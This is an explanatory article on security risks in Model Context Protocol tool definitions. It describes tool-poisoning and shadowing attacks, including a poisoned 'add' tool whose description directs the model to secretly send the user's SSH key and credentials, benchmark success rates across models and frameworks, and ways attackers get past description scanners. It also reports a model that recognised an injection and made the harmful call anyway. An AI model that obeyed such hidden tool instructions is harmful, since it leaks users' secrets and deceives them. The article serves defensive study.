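# Untrusted tool descriptions and tool definitions that change after approval

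## How an agent learns what its tools do

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are functions in other software that look up a record, send a message or delete a file. The model does not run these functions itself and normally does not see their code. It relies on a tool definition, a short text written by the tool's supplier that gives the tool's name and describes what it does and what inputs it takes. This creates a security risk because a supplier can write a definition that misleads the model, or replace a sound definition with a different one after a user has approved the tool.

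Both problems arise in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that MCP has since become the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. A major revision took effect on 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three roles. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or someone else's. The client is a component inside the host that talks to exactly one server, so an editor with two servers attached runs two clients. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) leaves consent and permissions to the host, which also keeps the full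 conversation. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot read that conversation or see into other servers. However, each server adds text to the conversation, and the same model reads all of that text.

### One tool, from definition to call

The official Python software kit, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK*, includes a demonstration server about fifteen lines long. Its only tool is a function named `add`, which takes two whole numbers, carries the comment "Add two numbers." and returns their sum. The developer writes no protocol code. According to the kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the software takes the tool's name from the function, its description from the comment and its input rules from the declared types of the two numbers.

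Once a host has connected to this server, its client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a list that holds one definition per tool. The demonstration leaves most optional fields empty; with a few of them filled in, the entry for `add` could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "add",
  "title": "Adder",
  "description": "Add two numbers.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
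    "properties": {
      "a": { "type": "integer", "description": "First number" },
      "b": { "type": "integer", "description": "Second number" }
    },
    "required": ["a", "b"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

| Field | What it is for | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifies the tool within its server | Model and client software |
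| `title` | Optional display name | User |
| `description` | Explains what the tool does and when to use it | Model |
| `inputSchema` | Sets out the permitted inputs, with types and notes on each | Model, and software that checks the inputs |
| `outputSchema` | Optional; sets out the structure of the result | Client software, sometimes the model |
| `annotations` | Optional hints about behaviour | Client software |

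The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, defines a tool's description as human-readable. This wording is a little misleading because it suggests a human reader, and a user may never look at the description. According to the protocol's schema, the formal list of every message and field, its practical purpose is that clients can use it to improve the model's understanding of the tool.

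Annotations are for the client. In the example, `readOnlyHint` marks `add` as a tool that changes nothing, and `openWorldHint` is false because the tool doesn't interact with outside systems. A client might use `readOnlyHint` to decide whether to ask the user before a call. If a server leaves annotations out, the client should assume by default that the tool can change things, perhaps destructively, and that it reaches outside systems.

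The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not prescribe how the client passes a tool definition to the model. Its *Architecture overview* describes a pattern in which the host gathers the tool lists from all its servers into one registry and makes that registry available to the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template that the company's API uses for the last step. The API builds a system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's messages, from each tool's name, description and input schema. The tool definitions come first in that prompt, followed by the application developer's own instructions. A sentence that a stranger wrote for a tool server can therefore end up directly above the developer's instructions for the whole application.

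Now the user asks for the sum of 1 and 2. The model picks `add` and produces the arguments, the host finds the client that belongs to the tool, and the client sends a `tools/call` request. Stripped of its routine metadata, it is tiny:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "add", "arguments": { "a": 1, "b": 2 } }
}
```

The server runs its function and returns 3. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model answers the user.

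The request has no field for the wording of the definition that the model read when it chose the tool. Its standard metadata covers only the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The function's code is not sent either. Since the July 2026 revision, any request can go to any running copy of a server, so the copy that answers the call need not be the one that supplied the definition (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Within the protocol, only a name links a definition to its function. In the demonstration server, the two are a line apart in the same file, but a developer could still change the plus sign to a minus sign without changing the comment.

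### Why a description works as an instruction

A tool description such as "Add two numbers." can affect what a language model does, because it is part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. In an ordinary program, the same sentence would be documentation for programmers, and the program would behave the same way if it were wrong or missing.

Developers rely on tool descriptions to tell a model when to use a tool. Anthropic's guidance calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when the model should and should not use it. One of its sample definitions, for a tool that looks up stock prices, states that the tool should be used when the user asks for the current price of a particular stock, which acts as a conditional instruction to the model. The MCP specification similarly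 advises server authors to put the expiry time in the description of a tool that creates something temporary, such as a shopping basket, so that the model can see it when deciding whether to create one.

*Writing effective tools for agents*, published by Anthropic, describes a harmless case in which a tool description changed a model's behavior. When Anthropic launched a web search tool for its model Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Engineers corrected this by improving the tool's description. Anthropic also credits precise refinements to tool descriptions for Claude Sonnet 3.5's record score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. It gives no measurements that isolate the effect of the wording in either case, so these anecdotes show that a description can redirect a model, but not how strongly.

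A model needs tool descriptions to use an unfamiliar tool. But it receives helpful descriptions and those written for other purposes through the same channel.

Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read for some other reason, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. According to the maintainers' post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this happens because models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Researchers have demonstrated the attack by putting instructions in a calendar event's description, using an agent that had both a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. In that case, the hostile text arrives in a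 tool's result. In an attack known as tool poisoning, the text is in the tool definition itself, so it is in the model's context before any tool has run.

### Honesty and constancy

The design therefore depends on whoever runs a server describing its tools honestly and continuing to do so. Honesty at approval means that the definition accurately describes the tool when someone approves it, and contains nothing meant to turn the model against its user. Constancy means that neither the definition nor the behaviour it describes changes after that approval.

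Deceptive tool definitions and definitions that change after approval are separate problems. One server may offer a deceptive definition from the first day and never change it, while another may offer a sound definition of `add` for six months and then change it overnight.

Checking whether a description is honest also differs from checking whether a definition has changed. To check honesty, someone has to compare the description with what the tool does and judge the purpose of the wording. If the server is remote, that person usually cannot read the code. Checking for changes is more mechanical, since the user or client can save a copy of the definition and compare it with what the server sends today. This comparison cannot show whether the original was honest or whether a change is for the worse. It also covers only the text, so it misses changes in what the tool does when the wording stays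 the same.

A change to a tool's definition is not suspicious in itself. MCP allows a server's set of tools to change over time and to differ between callers with different permissions. Developers also redefine a tool when they rewrite its description because the model keeps misusing it, as Anthropic did with web search. A rule that blocked every change would block these repairs too.

### What an approval covers

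A person who approves a tool or server accepts this presumption for it. The November 2025 *Specification* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and adds that users should understand what each tool does before authorizing it. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. MCP mandates no particular form of user interaction, so each host's developers decide how to ask for consent, and in practice the scope of an approval can vary widely.

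The broadest approval covers a whole server. The user installs the server, and the host treats the installation as permission. The Model Context Protocol maintainers observed in March 2026 that most clients work this way and make no finer distinctions. The approval covers every tool on the server's list and, because the list can change, may also cover tools that did not exist when the user agreed.

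A narrower approval covers one tool. The agent may then call `add` without asking again, but the approval doesn't extend to other tools on the same server. An even narrower approval covers a single call. The host asks the user before each call, preferably showing the arguments, which the specification recommends as a guard against data leaks. For `add`, the user would see that a 1 and a 2 are about to leave the host, but would still have to rely on the definition to know what the server will do with them. The definition is also already in the model's context by the time the user is asked, and refusing the call does not remove the definition.

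Asking the user to approve every tool call is safer but tiresome. The same maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment where it can do limited damage. A host can also approve calls by rule, such as calls to any tool that a trusted server has marked as read-only. Whether the user is asked then depends on a field in the tool's definition. Or the host can remember an earlier answer and apply it to later calls.

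A user who approves a tool is approving the definition they read. Suppose a user approves `add`, which is described as adding two numbers, and the host saves the approval under the tool's name. Some months later, the server's operator changes the definition so that `add` also takes a note on what the numbers are for, and stores the notes. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as keeping better records. The name still matches, so the host allows the call, although the user never agreed to send notes to anyone.

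Storing a user's approval under a tool's name is also unreliable because tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a `search`. Adding the name a server gives itself doesn't solve this, since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not verify that name and its schema advises clients against relying on it for security decisions. A careful host would tie the approval to something more reliable, such as the address it connects to. That would establish that the same server is answering, but not that the tool's definition is the one the user read. MCP's standard tool format has no field for a version number or a fingerprint of the text, so the host has to keep its own record of what the user approved to detect a change.

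## What the MCP specification says about trusting tool definitions

An approval based on a supplier's own account of a tool is only as reliable as the supplier, and the MCP specification tells clients to be wary. Its strictest rule applies to annotations, which are optional hints about a tool's behaviour. Its rules for the description, which is the part the model reads, are weaker and vaguer.

### The rules and their history

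The central rule is on the tools page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, in the revision dated 28 July 2026: "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The November 2025 revision has the same sentence. The specification follows a convention common in internet standards, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD a strong recommendation, but only when capitalized.

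The overview, the specification's introductory page, has a broader but weaker rule that "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations should be considered untrusted", with the same exception for trusted servers. The "should" is in lower case, so this is not a formal requirement, though the maintainers may well mean it seriously, since the consent rules on the same page are also in lower case. The sentence dates from the revision of 26 March 2025, which introduced annotations, as a copy hosted by Glama (2025) confirms. It was still there in November 2025 and in the overview that the Model Context Protocol maintainers drafted in June 2026 for the July revision. That revision's official list of changes, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), includes nothing on annotations or on how far to trust a tool definition.

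The schema contains a third version of the rule. A comment in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the Python SDK's copy of the July 2026 schema, says that annotations may not describe a tool faithfully and that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. The C# SDK's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, repeats the warning, so a developer who never opens the specification may still see it.

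The strict rule therefore covers only annotations. The overview's phrase probably includes the description field, since it gives annotations only as an example. But a developer can comply with every MUST on the tools page and still pass any description to the model unexamined. Anthropic's API builds the model's prompt from names, descriptions and input schemas, but not annotations, so only the general principle covers the tool text in the prompt.

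The security advice at the end of the tools page recommends that clients validate a tool's results before passing them to the model, show the user the inputs before a call, and log what the tools do. It doesn't include checking a tool's definition before the model reads it.

The page does require clients to reject a definition in one situation, which involves a syntax error. A server can specify that one of a tool's inputs be sent in the header of a web request, where network equipment can read it. If the header's name breaks the formatting rules, a client that connects over HTTP must drop the tool from its list. This rule doesn't apply to a description that tells the model to send the user's files to a stranger. The July revision also lets servers use any JSON Schema keyword in their input schemas. It adds rules on following references and limits on the resources a complex schema can consume.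 These protect the client's software, but they don't affect what the schema's text might persuade a model to do.

Extending the MUST from annotations to descriptions would be easy, but defining how a client should comply would be much harder. A client can distrust an annotation by ignoring it and asking the user an extra question. It can't just ignore a description, because the model needs one to use the tool. The client's developers could write a replacement, have somebody review the text, or let the model read it and then restrict what the model may do. The specification doesn't state which of these they should do.

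### Which servers count as trusted

All three versions of the rule make an exception for trusted servers. The specification gives no criteria for trusting a server, so each client's developers decide for themselves.

According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' March 2026 post on annotations, an enterprise that runs its own servers behind a login can base policy on their annotations, but annotations from a random server off the internet are "informational at best". Most servers that people install probably fall in between, and the usual practice of trusting any installed server doesn't distinguish among them. Under that practice, the specification's rule about untrusted servers almost never applies, because a client receives definitions only from servers that somebody has already attached to the host.

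*Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* (2026), from the vendor Stacklok, proposes a registry that checks annotations against a server's source code. Trust would then be based on evidence about the tool, which installation alone doesn't provide. The check would work less well for a remote server, because its operator could publish one version of the code and run another.

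The exception also applies to the whole server and has no end date. Once a client trusts a server, the rule no longer restricts how the client uses annotations on tools the operator adds or rewrites later. Some servers are proxies that combine tools from several other servers, so a client that trusts the proxy may be accepting definitions from suppliers nobody has assessed.

Outside reviewers have found this reliance on trust worrying. In *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), a proposal submitted to the body that standardizes internet protocols, Mohiuddin writes that a host trusts each server to limit its tools' effects correctly, but that in practice servers frequently fail to do so. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, concluded that the protocol's specification falls short on key security and privacy protections. That conclusion is about MCP as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence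 about the specification's wording on trust.

### Four hints and their defaults

The annotations consist of an optional display title and four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour. The definitions and defaults below come from the schema, and the client decisions come from the maintainers' post.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Decision a client could base on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation prompt |
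| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, rather than only adding things | true | If true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | If true, retry automatically after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | If true, examine the result for untrusted content |

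The second and third hints have meaning only if `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can neither destroy anything nor do damage by running twice. A false claim to be read-only therefore makes those two hints meaningless as well. The fourth hint matters as much after the call as before it, because it concerns what the result might contain. It is also the vaguest of the four, since an "outside entity" could be anything beyond the user's machine or anything beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs.

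Every annotation defaults to the worst case, with the intention that clients are most careful with a server whose developer never thought about annotations. A client that applies these defaults strictly gains nothing from reading an untrusted server's annotations, because each one either repeats what the client already assumed or would relax its caution based on a claim it has no reason to trust.

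In practice, according to the maintainers, clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and many servers have no annotations at all. MCP's own example server, which demonstrates the protocol's features, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, more than a year after the hints became part of the protocol. The contributor olaservo (2026) added the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. A client that applied the cautious defaults to unannotated tools would constantly ask for confirmation, which gives its developers a reason not to apply them.

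The most common use of annotations is to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations or displayed the annotations in the prompt. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

### The argument over hints that nobody can verify

Before MCP adopted annotations, its developers discussed whether clients could trust them. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how a client "makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, and above all those that describe how a tool operates.

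The maintainers compromised. The specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust hints by default. Each client then decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. This is less strict than Hosmer's rule, since a client may still display an annotation it doesn't trust or combine it with other evidence. The comment in the schema is closer to his position because it advises against basing any decision about tool use on an untrusted annotation.

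The maintainers disagree outright with Hosmer about the title. They consider it harmless even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems too relaxed. Under the schema, clients should show a tool's title in preference to its name, so the title may be what a user sees when deciding whether to allow a call. A server could get the user's consent to run a tool that deletes files just by giving it the title "Preview".

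The compromise only partly resolves Spahr-Summers's question. A trusted server's annotations are useful because a user can trust its operator to be honest without knowing which of its tools delete things. His question remains unanswered for servers that nobody has grounds to trust.

### A false read-only claim

The maintainers give the example of a server that falsely marks a tool as read-only and then deletes the user's files. Suppose a tool called `find_duplicates` is described as listing duplicate files in a folder and has `readOnlyHint` set to true, but its function erases the folder. The outcome depends on the client.

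A client that follows the rule and considers the server untrusted ignores the hint, assumes the tool could be destructive and asks the user for approval. The compromise has worked as intended, but the user may still lose the files. The prompt shows a tool called `find_duplicates` and the name of a folder. If it also shows the description, that text comes from the same server and supports the same lie. A user with no other information will probably approve the call.

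A client that trusts every installed server skips the prompt, so the files are gone before the user sees anything. This is hard to call a breach of the specification, which never rules out trusting a server because it is installed.

In a third arrangement, the host runs the server in a sandbox that can read the folder but not write to it. The deletion fails regardless of the tool's definition or what the user clicked. If the files are on a remote service, a read-only credential has the same effect. This is the only arrangement in which the user's safety doesn't depend on the server describing its tools truthfully, and the annotation plays no part in it.

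### Hints and contracts

The maintainers' post draws a general distinction between hints, which inform decisions, and contracts, which enforce them. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, it should instead be a contract, enforced by a part of the system such as access permissions, the network connection or the environment in which the tool runs. Someone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should block its network access rather than rely on a true-or-false field.

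`readOnlyHint` is awkward by this standard because its main use is to skip a confirmation, which is safe only if the hint is true. The maintainers accept that a host can't act on the hint when it comes from an untrusted server. With a trusted server, the hint saves the user some tiresome questions, but the host still needs other controls in case the server's author has made a mistake.

The case for annotations is stronger when the attacker does not run the server. The programmer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. A single successful prompt injection may be enough to make such an agent leak the private data. An honest email server could declare that its tools return text written by strangers. Once such a tool had run, the client could treat the conversation as tainted and require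 approval for anything that might send data out. The server has no motive to lie in this case, and the annotation gives the client information it would otherwise lack. This would not help against a malicious server, which would omit the annotation.

### The proposed annotations

By March 2026, contributors had filed five Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which are formal proposals to change MCP, for new annotations or closely related features. The maintainers set up an Interest Group to consider them together, and in April the group published its agenda in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*.

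| Proposal | What it would add | Status in March 2026 | On the group's April agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft | Yes, as a draft |
| SEP-1984 | A comprehensive set of annotations for governance and user experience | Draft | Yes, as a draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
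| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal | Not listed |

The July 2026 revision includes none of the five, and its schema still has the same four hints and a title. The agenda is explicitly incomplete, so the absence of the last three does not mean they were rejected. The group can only make recommendations, and any change to the specification must still go through the SEP process.

SEP-1913 is the most developed proposal. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it to address gaps they found running MCP in production. It would attach labels to requests and responses as well as to tools, so that a client could follow sensitive or untrusted data through a conversation. A Python reference implementation, submitted by kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would let a server declare whether a tool handles health records, personal details, financial data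 or credentials, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe its effects might be. In April 2026 that code was still awaiting acceptance into the group's experimental repository.

When SEP-1984 was still an early draft, Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, objected that he could not see what a client would do differently on receiving its annotations. The maintainers have since made that the first question they ask about any new annotation, and there is at least one answer for each of the four existing hints. They also ask whether the annotation needs to be true to be useful. `trustedHint` looks weak on this point if the server would set it, as it does the existing annotations, because a dishonest operator would have every reason to claim to be trustworthy. Judging by their names, `unsafeOutputHint` and `secretHint` would warn of risky results and confidential data, and an honest server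 could usefully give such warnings.

An organization that runs both the client and the servers can add its own labels without waiting for the specification to change, because tool definitions already have a field for custom metadata, `_meta`. Other companies' clients won't recognize those labels, so labels meant for everyone need a change to the specification. Such a change would give clients more statements from servers to weigh, but judging by their titles, the five proposals are all about annotations, and none is about the description.

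## How a dishonest tool definition steers the model

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification*. The report describes two experiments showing what a hostile tool description can do in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

### The poisoned `add` tool

The first experiment used a tool much like the `add` tool described earlier. It returned correct sums, but it also took a third input, a piece of text called `sidenote`, and the tool's description also gave the model instructions.

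Those instructions required the model to read two files before adding anything and to copy their contents into `sidenote`. One was Cursor's MCP settings file, which typically includes credentials for other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which lets whoever holds it log in to other computers as the user. The instructions included the false claim that the tool would not work otherwise. They also directed the model not to mention the files and to explain the mathematics of addition at length instead.

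The attack ran as follows:

1. The user connects the server. Cursor fetches its tool list, and the whole description enters the model's context.
2. The user asks for a simple sum, and the model chooses `add`.
3. The model opens both files, which it can do because Cursor's agent already has access to files on the user's machine.
4. The model prepares a call with the two numbers and puts the contents of the files in `sidenote`. Cursor asks the user to confirm the call.
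5. The user agrees, and the attacker's server receives the files as an ordinary input.
6. The server returns the right sum, and the user gets a correct answer along with some remarks on arithmetic.

The confirmation in step 4 should have stopped this, but Cursor's dialog showed a simplified tool name, and even its expanded view did not show the full input, so the key never appeared on the screen. The attack is also hard to spot in the server's code, where the function adds two numbers and ignores `sidenote`. A reviewer who read the code without the description would find only an unused input.

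Invariant Labs tested one client and gave no success rate, so its experiment shows that the attack can work but not how often.

### Steering other tools

A poisoned tool can steer the model without being run. In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email-sending tool and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. The agent then sent all emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient.

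In an attack that Invariant Labs calls shadowing, a malicious server's tool definition changes how the model uses a trusted tool from another server. For example, it can make the model send email to the wrong address through a trusted email tool. This works because the same model reads both servers' definitions. Asking the user for permission before each call to the malicious tool doesn't help, because the model never calls it. The user's log shows only the trusted email tool, and the wrong address in its inputs is the only clue. Invariant Labs later used shadowing against a WhatsApp tool, with a server that switched to the poisoned definition after approval.

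*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is a large benchmark built on this idea, with 1,348 test cases around 353 real tools from 45 real servers. In each case, a legitimate tool would carry out the harmful action and the poisoned tool would never run. Some poisoned tools were presented as a common function, such as a clock, with an instruction to read a private file first. Others were presented as a background security check that applied to any file operation. The most effective kind had the model change one value in a call the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that this change is hard for models to detect because the call still matches the user's request.

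Researchers found that an effective poisoned description has three parts: a condition for acting, the harmful action and a plausible reason for it. To test whether all three were necessary, they pasted instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for attacks hidden in tool results, into tool descriptions. These instructions had an action but no condition. On the model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-written descriptions. So for a model to obey it, the attacker's text has to resemble a real description, which also states when to do something and often why.

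### Which fields can carry instructions

Hostile text can go in a tool's parameter descriptions as well as in its main description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, points out that the input schema has description fields for individual parameters, and that these accept any text.

For *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, altered the official Python kit so that the server would put an instruction in different, less obvious parts of the schema, then observed how Cursor responded.

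| Where the instruction was | Result in Cursor |
|---|---|
| The type of a parameter | Failed: Cursor rejected the schema as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | Partly worked: the model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected its call |
| An invented schema field called `extra` | Worked |
| The name of a parameter | Worked, with an entirely innocent description |

In the last case, the parameter's name called for the contents of the user's SSH key file, and the model supplied them. These were individual trials in a single client, so they don't show which field is the most dangerous. They do show that checking a schema's syntax isn't enough, because Cursor's checks caught text where the format required something else, but an unusual name or an extra field can be valid.

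The best source for comparing the fields is *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* by Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026). WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to an AI agent, such as a tool for applying a coupon on a shop's page, so that the agent doesn't have to click through the page. Many pages also load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and the researchers examined what happens if one of those scripts adds a malicious tool. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the tool and sent it data from the user's task.

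In one experiment they kept the tool's behaviour the same and changed its definition field by field:

| What the attacker used | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral name and text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Read-only hint | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Parameter descriptions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Description and read-only hint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
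| Description and parameter descriptions | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

The 87% result for the read-only hint is probably misleading. It is startling for a single true-or-false value with no room for an instruction, but the tool's name also changed. The tool was called `diagnostic_probe` in the neutral case and `audit_logger` in all the others. The second name sounds like a routine part of office work and may account for some of the 87%. In a broader test over four kinds of task, a tool that relied on the read-only hint succeeded only 6% of the time.

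Tool names seem to matter. In the broader test, a tool with a plausible business name succeeded 39% of the time, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the name alone. But their example, `report_formatter`, also had a description warning that unformatted reports might display incorrectly, so the name can't explain the whole result.

Instructions in the parameter descriptions worked every time on Gemini and never on the other two models. A poisoned tool description alone always worked on Claude, but adding instructions to the parameter descriptions made the attack fail every time. Every figure for an individual model is a multiple of 20%, which suggests as few as five runs per model, so small differences mean little. Still, adding hostile text can evidently make an attack less effective, and one model may not need a defence that another does.

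Annotations can influence a model only if they are in its prompt, and Anthropic's API doesn't put them there. On a host that does, a false read-only hint could affect which tool the model chooses as well as whether the client asks for confirmation.

### A test across twelve frameworks

Most developers connect a model to MCP through an agent framework, a software library that fetches the tool definitions, gives them to the model and runs the calls it makes. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether these frameworks provide any protection. Their study, presented at a security workshop in November 2026, is the broadest test of tool poisoning so far.

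The two researchers, from the software company Dynatrace, tested 12 frameworks with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations, or cells. One of the 12 was a baseline that used OpenAI's API without a framework. In each cell, the agent had access to two servers. An honest server offered tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned material. A folder on the machine contained a planted secret. Another program simulated the attacker's internet address and logged every request it received. The user's own request was always harmless.

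Overall, attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 cells, or 22.9%. That total excludes 237 cells that ended in errors and 268 that the researchers skipped, mostly because four frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. Including the errors would put the rate between 22.4%, if all of them counted as failed attacks, and 24.9%, if all of them counted as successes.

The 22.9% figure includes some scenarios that put the hostile text in a tool's results or in other messages rather than in its definition. The study classes 26 of the 45 scenarios as direct tool poisoning through the description, and these succeeded in 27.2% of cells. Attacks that interfere with a call's parameters had the highest success rate of any type, 51.9%, which fits the pattern in MCPTox, but that figure comes from a single scenario. Attacks that hid text in invisible characters never succeeded.

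#### What counted as a success

Earlier benchmarks, including MCPTox, checked whether a model produced the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the calls, and they divided the successes by the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence | Cells | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The planted secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% |
| A request reached the address, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
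| The agent issued a harmful call, but nothing reached the address | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Confirmed theft of the secret therefore occurred in about 2.8% of all scored cells, far below the headline figure. But in 1,067 of the 1,371 cells in the largest group, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would receive everything in such a call, just as Invariant Labs' server received `sidenote`. Some of those calls may have contained only the attacker's address, so the true rate of harmful leaks is somewhere between 2.8% and the headline figure. Most of the other cells in the group were reads of the planted file, which don't involve the network.

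The measurements look sound. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second full run changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points.

#### Models and frameworks

The choice of model made far more difference than anything else:

| Model | Successful attacks / scored cells | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
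| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Fable 5's 0.4% result is partly due to the provider's content filter. In roughly 70 further cells, the filter blocked the request before the model could answer, and the study counts these as errors. A blocked request leaks nothing, so the 0.4% is still a fair measure of the risk to the user.

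Opus 4.8 explicitly cited the poisoned description in 223 refusals. But in 4 of its 10 failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitor that checked only for signs of awareness in the model's output would have misclassified those cases.

Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none checked a description's content before passing it to the model. The other three frameworks' rates differed for mechanical reasons. For example, AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still produced it. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had a rate of 34.4%.

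Pydantic AI scored 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. This blocked 250 cells in which the malicious server had copied the name of a legitimate tool, and the study counted them as resistant even though the model never saw the attack. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the others'. The refusal is still a useful defence against impersonation, but an attacker can avoid it by choosing a different name.

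### Scanning descriptions for hostile text

An obvious remedy is to have frameworks inspect tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged any description that contained typical instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), contained encoded text, or was longer than 500 characters. They ran it on their own scenarios and on 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers.

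The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 honest descriptions, or 7.2%. The search for instruction patterns found all 20 rejected scenarios. The encoding check caught nothing, because the attacks used a different encoding from those it looked for, and the length check caught only attacks that the pattern search had already found.

The scanner rejected 44% of scenarios, but that doesn't mean it would prevent 44% of successful attacks, because some scenarios succeeded more often than others. Some of the scenarios it missed placed the hostile text outside the description, where it didn't look. Others phrased the instruction as a company policy or wrote it in another language. Attacks that combined Chinese or German text with a claim about compliance succeeded in 66.0% of cells, among the highest rates in the study, and the scanner missed scenarios of this type.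 It also missed the invisible characters, but those had never worked on any model.

False alarms are also a problem, since at a rate of 7.2% a user with 100 honest tools would get about seven warnings. Six of the nine honest descriptions that the scanner flagged had only recommended another tool on the same server, which is good practice. A stricter scanner would probably flag more honest descriptions, and a looser one would miss more attacks. The attacker can also run the scanner before publishing a server and reword the description until it passes.

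### Who should check the definition

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organizations before publishing, and all five came back rejected. The responses differed in an instructive way:

- The maintainers of the MCP software kit, replying to a report about definitions that change after approval, said that protection comes from the host's review of tool calls.
- LangChain, which makes the most widely used framework in the study, replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information exactly as it receives it and is the wrong place for validation. It rejected a second report, about a function that skips checks on a tool's inputs, as intended behaviour.
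- Microsoft replied about AutoGen, a relative of the AG2 framework in the tests, that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, called the behaviour trusted configuration and expected users to vet servers themselves. It did agree to clarify its documentation.

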